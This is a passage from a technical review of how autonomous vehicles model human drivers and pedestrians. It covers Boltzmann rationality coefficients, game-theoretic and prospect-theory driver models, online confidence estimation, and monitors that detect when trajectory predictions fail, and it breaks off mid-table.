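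Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, worked out when this convention is enough for games between two Boltzmann-rational players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their method counts how often each player takes each action, estimates w from the log ratios of these frequencies, and then divides w by its length as above. They proved that the method finds a unique θ and temperature (the inverse of β) if the features vary independently enough and the players do not act entirely at random. With N observations, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, the best possible rate.

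In the simulations, the true temperature was 2 and θ had length 1. With 10,000 observations, the average error in θ was 0.12. An earlier method that has to assume a temperature had an error of 0.14 when it assumed the correct value, 0.50 when it assumed 1, and 1.04 when it assumed 4. Nearly all of the last two errors were in the scale of θ, because assuming half the true temperature roughly halves θ, which moves it by 0.5, and assuming double the true temperature roughly doubles θ, which moves it by 1. The estimated relative importance of the features was about right in every case.

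The new method needs the true length of θ, and an error in that length makes the estimated temperature wrong by the same factor. This error does not affect a planner that uses the fitted reward and β together, but it does affect one that reuses β with a different reward. The method replaces an assumption about rationality with one about the size of the reward, and behavior alone cannot confirm either. Virk and colleagues tested only randomly generated games, which differ from traffic because both drivers lose in a crash.

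### Drivers who respond to each other

For a driver turning left across traffic, the value of going depends on whether the oncoming driver brakes, and the oncoming driver's best choice likewise depends on whether the first driver goes. In a quantal response equilibrium, both drivers choose actions according to the Boltzmann formula. Each driver's Q is averaged over the other's likely actions, and the two sets of probabilities must be consistent with each other.

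Suppose each driver gains 1 by going while the other yields, loses 3 if both go, and gets 0 for yielding. If the other driver goes with probability p, going is worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p on average. With β = 1, the model's probability that each driver goes matches the probability it assumes for the other at p ≈ 0.38, where going is worth about −0.5. Both drivers then go in about 14% of encounters. In one Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfect rationality, one driver always goes and the other always yields, so they never collide.

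*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* applies this idea to drone recordings of two intersections in Florida. It handles the scale problem by making the weights on safety, efficiency and traffic rules add up to one. The researchers fitted the model to 70% of 819 video frames. On the rest, it correctly predicted the acceleration choice for 78.8% of turning vehicles and 78.5% of oncoming ones. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers kept the parameters from whichever training round scored best on the test data. They also did not report how well a Nash model predicts the same recorded choices. They compared the two models only in simulation, where 1,000 runs produced 19 collisions with the fitted model, 15 with its unfitted starting values and 23 with the Nash model, differences small enough that they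 could be chance.

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used the same equilibrium to generate simulated traffic. Here Q depends on β because it includes the other drivers' future behavior. The researchers therefore solved the whole game again for each of seven values of β between 1 and 20, scored each solution on human trajectories and refined the best one. The fitted β averaged 7.2, but it was about 9.1 for highway merging and 5.4 for left turns across traffic. Choosing β by scene improved the fit by 6% over a fixed value of 10.

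On average, their model needed 2.83 bits to encode a recorded action, where fewer bits mean a better prediction. A game with perfectly rational drivers needed 3.44 bits, so allowing for noise clearly helped. A diffusion model, which has no rationality coefficient, needed 2.87 bits, a difference within the variation between training runs. The results are preliminary because the simulations ran inside a learned model of traffic and the paper still contains unresolved citations.

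A third application concerns cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap in the next lane. In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) learned the reward weights from HighD and let them absorb β. The fitting procedure kept each weight between −2 and 2, and several weights in the simplest version ended at exactly 2. Because the weights include β, this limit restricts how decisive the modeled drivers can be.

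About 21.5% of the cases were cut-ins, so a model that always predicts "stay" is right 78.5% of the time. Song's most accurate version was right 76.4% of the time. It detected 24% of the cut-ins, and 51% of its alarms were correct. Another version, which also used the last half second of motion, detected 49% of the cut-ins, and 42% of its alarms were correct. Either version is more useful to a planner than a model that never predicts a cut-in, despite being less accurate.

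Song reports a much larger advantage over an older model based on physical safety measures. The older model supposedly detected 39% of cut-ins, with only 4.4% of its alarms correct. These numbers cannot both be right, because detecting 39% of the cut-ins means correct alarms in 8.4% of all cases, and if those were only 4.4% of the alarms, there would be almost twice as many alarms as cases. The training also gave extra weight to cut-ins, which pushed the predicted probabilities above the real frequencies. A planner with a 1% risk limit would have to correct the probabilities before using them.

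### Drivers who weigh risk differently

Quantal response models still assume that people average over outcomes correctly. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, drops that assumption. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, losses count for more, and a weighting function distorts the probabilities:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

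With γ = 1, w(p) equals p. With γ = 0.6, a 5% chance counts as 13% and a 95% chance as 78%. Suppose entering a roundabout ahead of another car is worth 10 if that car yields and 0 if it does not, and waiting is worth 8 for certain. At a 95% chance of yielding, the expected value of entering is 9.5, so a driver who uses the true probability enters. A driver with γ = 0.6 values entering at only 7.8 and waits.

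In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) fitted such a model to recordings of cars merging into a roundabout. They learned the reward from driving that involved no decision to pass or yield, and used both cars' arrival times to estimate the chance that the other car would yield. They then fitted γ and an exponent α that controls how value grows with gains. The model predicted better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data.

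It is less clear how much of this success came from prospect theory. The comparison did not include an ordinary Boltzmann model with the same reward. With the reference point at zero, the fitted equations contain only gains, so loss aversion has no effect. The final step also has no separate β. Since α changes the differences between values, it may partly have the same effect as β, in which case the fitted α does not measure attitude to risk alone.

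*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compares two models' predictions with people's actual choices, but in a cup-stacking task rather than in traffic. Participants worked with a robot and could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward or an unstable one with a higher average reward. They overwhelmingly built the stable one. A robot with a risk-aware model predicted this, while a robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality predicted the unstable tower, so it got in the way and had to replan. The natural logarithm of the divergence between predicted and actual choices was −8.7 for the risk-aware model and −1.3 for the Boltzmann model, where lower is better.

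Fitting β more carefully would not have closed that gap. With two options, the Boltzmann formula never gives the lower-valued one more than half the probability, whatever β is. When most people choose that option, the best fit is β = 0, which gives both options equal probability even though people's choices are highly consistent.

### Recording errors by scene type

The fitted β and the typical errors both vary between scenes, so one overall score can mislead. Suppose a model picks the wrong maneuver in 2% of 900 highway scenes and in 30% of 100 left turns. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, which looks acceptable, but a planner that relies on the model at intersections will often receive a wrong prediction.

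Designers should therefore keep separate records for each type of scene. A useful record contains the number of scenes, the predicted and actual frequency of each maneuver, the errors in time gap and time to collision, and the position error one, two and three seconds ahead. It also contains β and the reward and feature scales it belongs to. The full range of errors is worth keeping as well as the average, because methods such as conformal calibration use past errors to set safety margins.

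It also helps to store the probability the model assigned to each recorded action. If actions in ordinary left turns usually have a predicted probability of around 0.2 and rarely fall below 0.02, several in a row below 0.02 suggest that the model does not fit the driver ahead. The same run of low probabilities might be normal at a busy roundabout. Recordings of human traffic cannot show how people react to the automated vehicle itself, so designers also need data from the vehicle's own drives.

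## Estimating confidence in the model while driving

A β fitted to recordings describes drivers in general, but a particular driver may have a goal or see an obstacle that the model doesn't include. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a hidden quantity that can change from moment to moment. The planner infers β from how well the model has just predicted this driver, and relies more on the next forecast when those predictions were accurate.

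### One round of the update

The planner first works out which action the road user took by running the motion model backwards from the measured positions. If a pedestrian moves 0.3 m east and 0.4 m north in half a second, the action was walking at 1 m/s, about 53° north of east. Lu and colleagues point out that this works only if the observed states are enough to determine the action, a condition that earlier work had left unstated.

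Next, the planner calculates how probable that action was under each β on a short list. A continuous range would take too long to update, and Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, already worked much better than one fixed value. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to update the belief over these values.

The last step makes old evidence fade, because a driver who has been predictable for a minute may stop being so. The planner moves the belief slightly toward a uniform one, for example by

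b(β) ← (1 − ε)·b(β) + ε/N,

where N is the number of β values and ε, between 0 and 1, is the forgetting rate. The forecast for the next action is the average of the forecasts for each β, weighted by this belief.

### Two observations at the crossroads

In the crossroads example, the model assumes that the oncoming driver wants to enter the side road, with Q-values of 0 for turning right, −2 for going straight and −4 for stopping. Suppose the planner considers β = 0.1, 1 and 5, starts with equal belief in each, and ignores forgetting for now. The car then goes straight in two observations in a row.

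| Observations of "straight" | Belief in β = 0.1 | Belief in β = 1 | Belief in β = 5 | Forecast of "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00000002 | 0.31 |

The first observation all but eliminates β = 5, which had given going straight a probability of 1 in 22,000. After that, the predicted probability of going straight rises slowly, and it can never exceed one third, however long the car keeps going straight. For any single β, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(2β) + e^(−2β)), which peaks at 1/3 when β = 0. Lowering β spreads probability more evenly across the actions, but the model still does not include a preference for going straight. More generally, with n actions, lowering β cannot raise an action's probability above 1/n if its Q is no higher than the average.

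This hardly matters for a single step, because a planner with a 1% risk limit waits whether the forecast is 31% or 99%. It matters a great deal over several steps. At β = 0, the chance of going straight five times in a row is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%, so the same planner could treat a spot that the car reaches only in that way as safe. In *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, Fridovich-Keil (2020) describes confidence-aware prediction as effectively reverting to an adversarial mode when the model no longer fits what people do. That description is fair one step ahead, when there are few actions, but too strong for longer forecasts.

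### How fast to forget

Suppose the car instead behaves as if it is turning right for ten observations and then starts going straight. Without forgetting, β = 0.1 becomes the most probable value after eight observations of going straight. If the car first behaves as if it is turning right for fifty observations, this takes 38. With ε = 0.05, it takes three observations of going straight after the run of ten and two after the run of fifty. It takes fewer after the longer run because that run has also reduced the probability of β = 1, the main alternative to β = 0.1 once the car goes straight.

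The drawback of forgetting is that the planner can never become fully confident. With ε = 0.05, the predicted probability of going straight stays above 2% even for a driver whose every action fits a right turn, so a planner with a 1% limit would never turn in front of that driver. At ε = 0.02, the probability can fall to about 0.9%, just below the limit. Designers therefore need to choose the forgetting rate and the risk limit together. ε is probably too high if the vehicle keeps waiting for cars that are plainly turning, and it is too low if confidence stays high for seconds after a driver's behavior changes.

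The right ε also depends on how often the planner updates. With ε at 5%, a planner that updates twice a second replaces about 10% of the belief each second, and one that updates ten times a second replaces about 40%.

Instead of using a rate, Lu and colleagues reset the belief over goals and β to uniform whenever a person left a goal. That makes sense for a shopper who has just picked up one item and is heading for the next. The closest equivalent on the road is a car that has just cleared a junction, but a driver can also change plans halfway along a street, and a reset tied to places would not trigger then.

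### Inferring goals and β together

Adding the missing goal is the obvious way to fix the crossroads forecast. The planner then uses joint inference to update its belief over every pair of a goal and a β. Suppose it adds the goal of going straight on, for which the Q-values of going straight and turning right are swapped, and starts with equal belief in all six pairs. It then gives "straight" a probability of 0.45 at the start, 0.75 after one observation and 0.86 after two. With only the side road as a goal, this probability had stuck at 0.31.

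Joint inference also helps when the driver does something that neither goal explains. If the car stops, the probability of each goal stays at one half, as it did when β was fixed at 1. But the probability of β = 0.1 rises from 0.33 to 0.94, because stopping was very unlikely at the higher values. The planner still cannot infer why the car stopped, but its forecasts for both goals are now much wider.

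The drawback is the number of pairs to track. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues used five values of β and 21 goals, which makes 105 pairs per person, with up to five people in the room. They kept the full set of pairs so that β could differ between goals. Someone may walk directly if they are heading for the exit, but wander if they are heading for a shelf. They also stored the logarithms of the probabilities, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition and prevents numerical errors. At the crossroads, each observation of going straight makes β = 5 about 7,000 times less probable relative to β = 0.1. Without the logarithms, a computer working in single precision would round the probability of β = 5 to zero after roughly a dozen of these observations, and Bayes' rule alone could never raise it again.

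Fisac and colleagues consider joint inference practical when the unknown parameter has a few distinct values, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. For parameters such as a walking speed or the weights of a neural network, they suggest a version that needs less computation. The planner keeps one running estimate of the parameter and updates only the belief over β, as if the estimate were correct. Their system estimated walking speed this way, using a running average of recent measurements.

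A running estimate works well for quantities that change smoothly, where a small error does little harm, but poorly for goals, because the second most likely goal may lead somewhere completely different. If the running estimate of a car's goal at the crossroads is the side road and the car goes straight, that only lowers the planner's confidence, and the forecast is back under its ceiling of one third until the estimate changes. The planner should judge how well the model fits a new observation before adjusting the estimate to it, because otherwise the model will look better than it was.

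When even a running estimate is too expensive, Fisac and colleagues suggest waiting for confidence to fall and re-estimating the parameters only then.

### How soon the planner can notice

Even a well-chosen update needs a few observations. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the minimum number. They treated the planner's belief as a state that the person's actions change, and found which actions would bring it to a target value soonest. In their simulation, the model assumed that a pedestrian in a bookstore was walking to the door. The planner used only two possible values, β = 0 and β = 1, observed the pedestrian every 0.45 seconds, and counted the model as failed once the belief in β = 0 reached 90%.

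From even odds, the fastest possible detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the pedestrian started. The space near the door was open, so a pedestrian who did not want to leave could walk away from it. In a cramped corner, every step that avoided the shelves could lead to the door or to somewhere else.

An optimistic starting belief made detection slower. If each step is, for example, three times as probable under β = 0 as under β = 1, raising the belief in β = 0 from 50% to 90% takes two steps, because the odds have to grow 9-fold. Starting from 10%, the odds have to grow 81-fold, which takes four steps.

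Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a vehicle should replan at intervals shorter than the shortest detection time and be more careful around people in tight spaces. Both precautions matter more on the road, where a car at 50 km/h covers about 12 m in 0.9 seconds and 38 m in 2.72 seconds. These detection times are best cases, and detection will take longer when a driver's actions are more ambiguous.

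The same calculation can give the longest time a planner might need to identify a goal. Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or also turn left. The car's planner prepared for both goals until a branching time, then for only one. When it started from even odds and branched after a third of a second, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the cars overlapped by 0.76 m on average at their closest. When it waited until the calculated worst-case time to branch, they stayed 0.55 m apart. Preparing for both goals throughout kept them 0.73 m apart, but the automated car ended 6.9 m from its goal instead of 3.4 m.

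The worst-case time depends on two assumptions, that the driver has one of the two goals and that the driver takes only actions to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.27 for that goal. A driver looking for a parking space could violate both, and then the planner may branch toward the wrong goal with high confidence.

### Settings that distort the estimate

The lowest β on the list determines how wide the forecast can become. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) recommends choosing it based on the spread of actions the vehicle should guard against when confidence is low. If the list at the crossroads contained only 1 and 5, the forecast of "straight" could never exceed 12%. Too few values can also make the forecast jump from narrow to wide when the belief moves from one value to the next. Ten values between 0.05 and 10, each about 1.8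 times the one before, avoid most of this jumping. If the belief concentrates at the top of the list, higher values may be missing. If it concentrates near zero, adding lower values changes little, because the forecast is already almost uniform and the problem lies in the goals or the reward.

The right value of β depends on the time step. In the walking example, Q is a distance in meters, so a 1 m step toward the goal is worth 2 more than a 1 m step away from it. If the planner updates ten times as often, each step is 0.1 m long and the difference is only 0.2. The model then needs a β ten times as high to give the same odds for the same person, and a list of β values that worked for the longer time step gives forecasts that are far too wide.

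Frequent updates also cause a problem, because Bayes' rule as used here counts every observation as independent evidence, while a driver decides once and then spends several seconds carrying out the decision. At the crossroads, one observation of going straight multiplies the odds of β = 0.1 over β = 1 by 2.8. Ten camera frames of the same movement multiply them by about 30,000. A typical symptom is a belief that swings from near certainty in one value of β to near certainty in another. The planner can update less often, or raise each probability to a power such as 1/10 so that ten frames count as one observation.

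Sensor noise can make a pedestrian who is walking straight look erratic. Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at 1 m/s, and the measured position is off by about 5 cm in each direction, with independent errors. Over 0.1 seconds the pedestrian moves 10 cm, but the difference between two measurements has a typical sideways error of 7 cm, which turns the apparent heading by 35°. Over half a second, the same error turns it by only 8°. A longer time step therefore gives a cleaner estimate of β but slows detection.

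The early experiments largely avoided this difficulty. Fisac and colleagues tracked people with an infrared motion-capture system and acknowledged that a more realistic setting would need other sensors, such as lidar. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise assumes that the robot has the person's exact position, and notes that in practice it would have to estimate this. Lu and colleagues used an ordinary depth camera and saw several near misses between the robot and people, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches in the model. Comparing confidence across everyone in view is a good way to tell these two causes apart. If it drops for all road users at once, or falls steadily with distance from the sensor, measurement error is the more likely cause. The planner can then average each action's probability over the positions that the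 measurement error allows, instead of treating the measured position as exact.

### Confidence in newer predictors

Many newer predictors have no β to adjust. If a neural network predicts an average path and a spread around it, the planner can widen the spread when recent forecasts were poor. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, instead use confidence to decide how much the planner should count on each driver to respond to the automated vehicle.

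The planner BIBeR (Bayesian Iterative Best Response) starts with a neural network that predicts five possible paths for each nearby road user and the probability of each path. The network predicts each road user's paths separately, without accounting for what the automated vehicle is about to do. A rule-based generator adds 128 candidate paths for the vehicle. All the paths cover the next four seconds.

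BIBeR then reweights these paths in rounds. In each round it goes through the vehicle and the other road users in turn, and raises the weights of the paths that do best given everyone else's current weights:

w_new = w · exp(c·R).

Here R is the reward of a path, which includes penalties for collisions and for coming too close, and c is the planner's confidence in that road user, between 0 and 1. The formula has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, with c in place of β. If c is high, the forecast can shift toward the driver braking to let the vehicle merge. If c is zero, the weights don't change, and the planner uses the network's original forecast.

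BIBeR estimates c by comparing how well the reweighted and original forecasts explain what the road user just did. It takes the most probable path from each forecast, scores the observed position with a bell curve around that path, and applies Bayes' rule. This only measures how good the forecasts are relative to each other, so c can rise even when both are bad. For example, if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 m and c starts at 0.5, c rises to 0.62 when the reweighted forecast is exactly right and the original is 1 m off. It rises to 0.97 when the reweighted forecast is 3 m off and the original is 4 m off.

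Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. Their most informative comparison is with SPDM, a planner that uses the same kind of candidate paths but assumes other road users keep a constant velocity. The scores below, out of 100, come from tests in which a learned model controlled the other traffic.

| Test | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Validation scenes (Val14) | 88.5 | 87.4 |
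| Randomly chosen scenes | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Hard scenes | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Lane changes in traffic | 63.4 | 70.0 |

BIBeR was clearly better at lane changes, where a driver often has to rely on others to make room, and slightly worse in ordinary traffic. Its advantage depended on how the other drivers were simulated. When they followed simple car-following rules, BIBeR scored 81.2 on the lane changes and SPDM scored 84.1. A version of BIBeR that first discarded candidates using constant-velocity forecasts scored 84.5.

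These scores cover the whole planner, so they do not isolate the effect of confidence. To isolate it, Distelzweig and colleagues reran the tests with the confidence estimate switched off. With it on, the vehicle kept the time to collision above 0.95 seconds in more scenes, especially during lane changes, but the other measures, including collisions, showed no consistent trend. The researchers conclude that the estimate plays a crucial role in safety. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since the lane-change test has only 30 scenes and each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. The software did not reach the usual ten updates a second, although two rounds of reweighting worked nearly as well as ten and would save time.

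### Noise or ignorance

This use of β mixes a person's noise with errors in the model. Researchers can separate the two when they know what the person wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does so with a calibration phase, in which people respond to a reward that the robot already knows. Researchers can then attribute the remaining noise to the person, but a vehicle cannot run such a calibration with a stranger at a junction.

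The usual reply is that the planner does not need to distinguish between the causes of the model's errors. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, use the model's current accuracy to set the confidence in its next predictions, whatever caused the errors. When a vehicle is about to turn across someone's path, detecting that the forecast is unreliable matters more than explaining why. This reply is convincing for the next second or so.

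This approach is weaker for longer forecasts. A pedestrian who wanders at random and one who walks steadily toward an unmodeled goal across the road may both push the confidence estimate β close to zero. The forecast then assumes random steps, which largely cancel out over time, so it describes the first pedestrian quite well but badly underestimates how far the second will get.

The two pedestrians also call for different responses. The vehicle can do little but leave the wanderer more room, but it could predict the second pedestrian well if it added a goal across the road to its model. Ten steps in the same direction are evidence for that goal, because they are unlikely to happen by chance. A planner that tracks only β cannot use this evidence, because the closest explanation in its hypothesis space is random walking.

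## Recognizing behavior that no hypothesis explains

Suppose the planner at the crossroads observes two oncoming drivers, and its model includes only one goal, the side road. In ten observations, the first driver acts as if turning right four times, going straight three times and stopping three times. The second driver goes straight all ten times. The best-fitting β is about 0.08 for the first driver and 0 for the second, so the planner treats them almost alike, even though the first driver is erratic, perhaps with a weak preference for the side road, and the second is consistently doing something that the model leaves out.

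Bayes' rule only ranks the hypotheses against each other, so the planner must also check whether the observations would be plausible if the best hypothesis were true.

### Testing the best explanation

No β gives "straight" a probability above one third, so observing it ten times in a row has a probability of at most (1/3)^10, or about 0.00002, under every hypothesis, even if β changes between observations.

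A low probability is not enough, because at β = 0 every specific sequence of ten actions has this same probability, including the first driver's. The designer has to choose in advance a pattern to test for, such as how often the most frequent action occurs. Random choice produces a split of four, three and three 21% of the time, but the same action ten times only about once in 20,000 tries.

A pedestrian's distance from the starting point works in the same way. Ten 1 m steps in random directions typically end about 3 m from the start, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 such walks end 9 m away or farther. If β is low but the pedestrian is 9 m from the start after ten steps, a missing goal explains this much better than noise does.

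The threshold determines both how quickly the planner raises an alarm and how often it raises a false one. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the planner at the crossroads raises the alarm after eight observations of going straight, and with a threshold of 1 in 100, after six. A vehicle that tests 5,000 road users a day at the stricter threshold could still have up to five false alarms a day, and more if it repeats the test throughout each encounter. These figures assume independent observations, but drivers often continue one maneuver for seconds, so designers should use recorded traffic to measure how long ordinary runs of the same action last.

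Checking whether unexpected behavior persists reveals only some of the goals missing from a model. For example, a driver looking for a parking space slows down, speeds up and stops again, which looks much like noise even though the driver has a clear purpose.

### Low confidence under every reward

Bobu and colleagues turned joint inference over β and the reward weights θ into a test for missing features. Their robot flags a possible missing feature if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. A low β under one θ may only mean that this θ is wrong, but a low β under all of them suggests that the reward lacks something the person cares about. They fixed the length of θ at one to make the β values comparable, and suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated examples.

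In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they had to keep it away from their own bodies, the reward had no feature for that distance, and the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

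The method worked less well in two other tasks. When the person started in a different position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop. In the other task, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a feature that the robot's model included. They lowered the cup gradually, but the model treated lowering it immediately as optimal, so a single demonstration seemed to fit the model poorly. The result was clear only when all 12 demonstrations were used together.

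The second method is for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Joint inference was too slow for this, so the robot estimates β from the effort of the push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the modeled features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of u, and λ is the weight on effort. For example, with k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, the estimate β̂ is 3.5 if ‖u\*‖² = 9, but only 0.44 if ‖u\*‖² = 2. In the second case, most of the effort went into something the features do not measure. The robot then uses labeled examples to convert β̂ into the probability that its features explain the push, and it learns less from the push when this probability is low.

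In recorded corrections from another 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). In a final study, 12 participants corrected the robot in four tasks, two of which involved a feature its model lacked. Estimating β led to significantly better final behavior than a fixed β in those two tasks (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning, although they did not feel that the robot understood the task better.

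The flag is easy to apply to traffic, with goals in place of reward weights, but the formula for β̂ does not transfer because it relies on physical pushes meant to teach the robot something. The safe response also differs, since the robot could ignore a push that no hypothesis explained, or stop and ask, but a vehicle cannot ignore a pedestrian whose movement no hypothesis explains.

Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice rule. A driver who has an ordinary goal but plans only a short way ahead could therefore trigger the flag. A large hypothesis space can lead to missed flags, since one of its hypotheses will nearly always fit a short observation.

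### Measuring surprise

Predictors based on neural networks often have no β to estimate, but they assign probabilities to future positions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) compares four measures of surprise using such a predictor at the robotaxi company Waymo. The simplest measure is surprisal, −ln P(x), where P(x) is the predicted probability of what happened. Its drawbacks are that even the most likely outcome has a surprisal above zero and that, for continuous positions, the result depends on the size of the cells into which the designer divides the road. Halving the cell size adds about 0.69 to every value.

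Residual Information avoids both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one:

ln(P_max / P(x)).

For a Boltzmann model, the surprise score is β(Q_max − Q(u)). At the crossroads, going straight scores 2 at β = 1, 0.2 at β = 0.1, and 0 at β = 0. A planner that lowers β because its predictions are failing therefore also lowers the score that revealed the failure. To avoid this, it can keep a second copy of the model, with β fixed at the value that fits recorded traffic, and use that copy only to measure surprise.

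The other two measures compare an older prediction with a newer one for the same future moment. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It can rise early, because sudden braking changes the car's predicted position before its current position has changed much. But it also rises when the driver takes one of two actions that were both expected.

Antithesis counts only outcomes that were less likely than average in the old prediction and are more likely in the new one. Suppose the old prediction gives 49% to staying in the lane, 49% to changing lanes and 2% to braking hard. If the new prediction gives 98% to changing lanes and 1% to each of the others, Bayesian surprise is 0.63 and Antithesis is zero. If the new prediction instead gives 90% to braking hard and 5% to each of the others, both measures exceed 3.

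Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied the measures to two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn. For Antithesis, they compared predictions made two seconds apart. Antithesis peaked lower when the gap was shorter and earlier when it was longer. They set no alarm threshold and did not measure detection delay or false alarms, so the study does not show how well the measures would work as a monitor.

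### Adding up evidence over time

A single bad forecast may be chance, while a run of them probably is not. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that the prediction error e has changed from its usual distribution f to a worse one, g:

S_new = max(0, S + ln(g(e)/f(e))).

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and their mean is 1 m in familiar traffic and 2 m in unfamiliar situations. Each error e then adds e − 1.5 to S. In familiar traffic, S drifts down toward zero. In unfamiliar situations, it grows by 0.5 per step on average and reaches a threshold of 4 in about eight steps. But if errors in dense city traffic normally average 2 m, the same detector will keep sounding the alarm there.

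Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found such a pattern in three traffic datasets. Errors fell into a low mode and a high mode, and the high mode made up between 6% and 42% of the total. Their detector assigns each new error to the more probable mode, compares it with that mode's usual distribution, and keeps a separate total for each mode. The threshold is

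h = (2/d²) · ln((1 − m)/a),

where a is the target rate of false alarms, m is the target rate of missed detections, and d is the smallest change that counts. They set d to 0.5 times the recent standard deviation in the low mode and 0.3 times in the high mode, and smoothed h over time. One weakness is that the error itself determines the mode. When a forecast starts to fail, the detector may assign the large error to the high mode, where it looks fairly normal.

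Guo and Su created the unfamiliar situations by slightly altering recorded paths to mislead the predictor. In a simulation where the modes persisted for a while before switching, an ordinary CUSUM took 18.7 steps to detect the change and had a false alarm about every 1,200 steps. The new detector took 11.2 steps, with a false alarm about every 2,200.

Those figures assume that the detector is given the new error distribution in advance. In another test, it was given only the direction of the change, an increase in errors, and took 12.4 steps to detect it with a false-alarm rate of 0.035. By the paper's definition, that is one false alarm every 29 steps. If a step lasts half a second, the delay is about 6 seconds and a false alarm comes every 14 seconds. When the detector was given the full distribution, the rate was still 0.034. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,200 steps in the simulation,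 so the practical false-alarm rate is uncertain.

Even the shorter delays are too long to react to a driver who suddenly crosses the vehicle's path. The method also cannot measure the average error of a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed. It is better suited to detecting that the vehicle has entered a kind of traffic that its predictor predicts poorly.

### Gradient scores

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, avoid the wait by testing the predictor on movement the vehicle has already observed. They keep the part of the network that encodes the scene and train a second output module to predict the later half of the observed path from the earlier half. The score is the length of the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the values entering the module's last layer, which roughly measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes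 in those values. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds.

De Vita and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance. On a dataset with new cities and weather, the gradient reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and 51% for the loss alone. On a second dataset, they removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and used the removed paths as the unfamiliar cases. AUROC was 70% to 79%, but unfamiliar paths in this dataset often had lower gradients than familiar ones, which they attribute to poor training. An alarm that sounds only when the gradient is high could miss such paths.

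The best results came from a driving simulator, where the score one second before a crash separated crashes from safe driving with an AUROC of about 96% at intersections and roundabouts. But half of the 2,000 test episodes ended in a crash. If only one episode in 10,000 did, a monitor that caught 90% of crashes and gave a false alarm in 10% of safe episodes would be correct in only about one of every 1,100 alarms. The study proposes no general threshold and does not report how the delay changes with the false-alarm rate.

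### Errors that matter to the planner

All the monitors above can respond to prediction errors that don't affect the vehicle. If a driver is forecast to stay alongside the vehicle's lane but turns away from it, the forecast was wrong, but the vehicle can carry on. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues note that surprise needs a relevance filter for this reason.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) focuses the test on relevant errors by measuring them through the planner's cost, which rises when another road user gets close or a collision becomes imminent. The predictor generates M possible futures, and the planner calculates the cost of each. An alarm sounds if the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of the predicted costs. The test is meant to detect costs in the top fraction p of the predicted distribution.

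If the true cost is below that top fraction, a false alarm requires that at most n of the M samples fall inside it. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

Σ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i), with the sum running from i = 0 to n.

With p = 5% and n = 0, the sum is 0.95^M, so 59 samples keep the bound just below 5%. The bound on missed detections is one minus the sum, so the bounds can guarantee a low rate for only one of the two kinds of error.

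To test the detector, Farid and colleagues hand-labeled 2,568 forecasts from 260 driving scenes, and only 3.5% contained a harmful error. The table shows each method at its best threshold. The last column follows from the two error rates and the 3.5% share of forecasts with harmful errors.

| Method | Harmful errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
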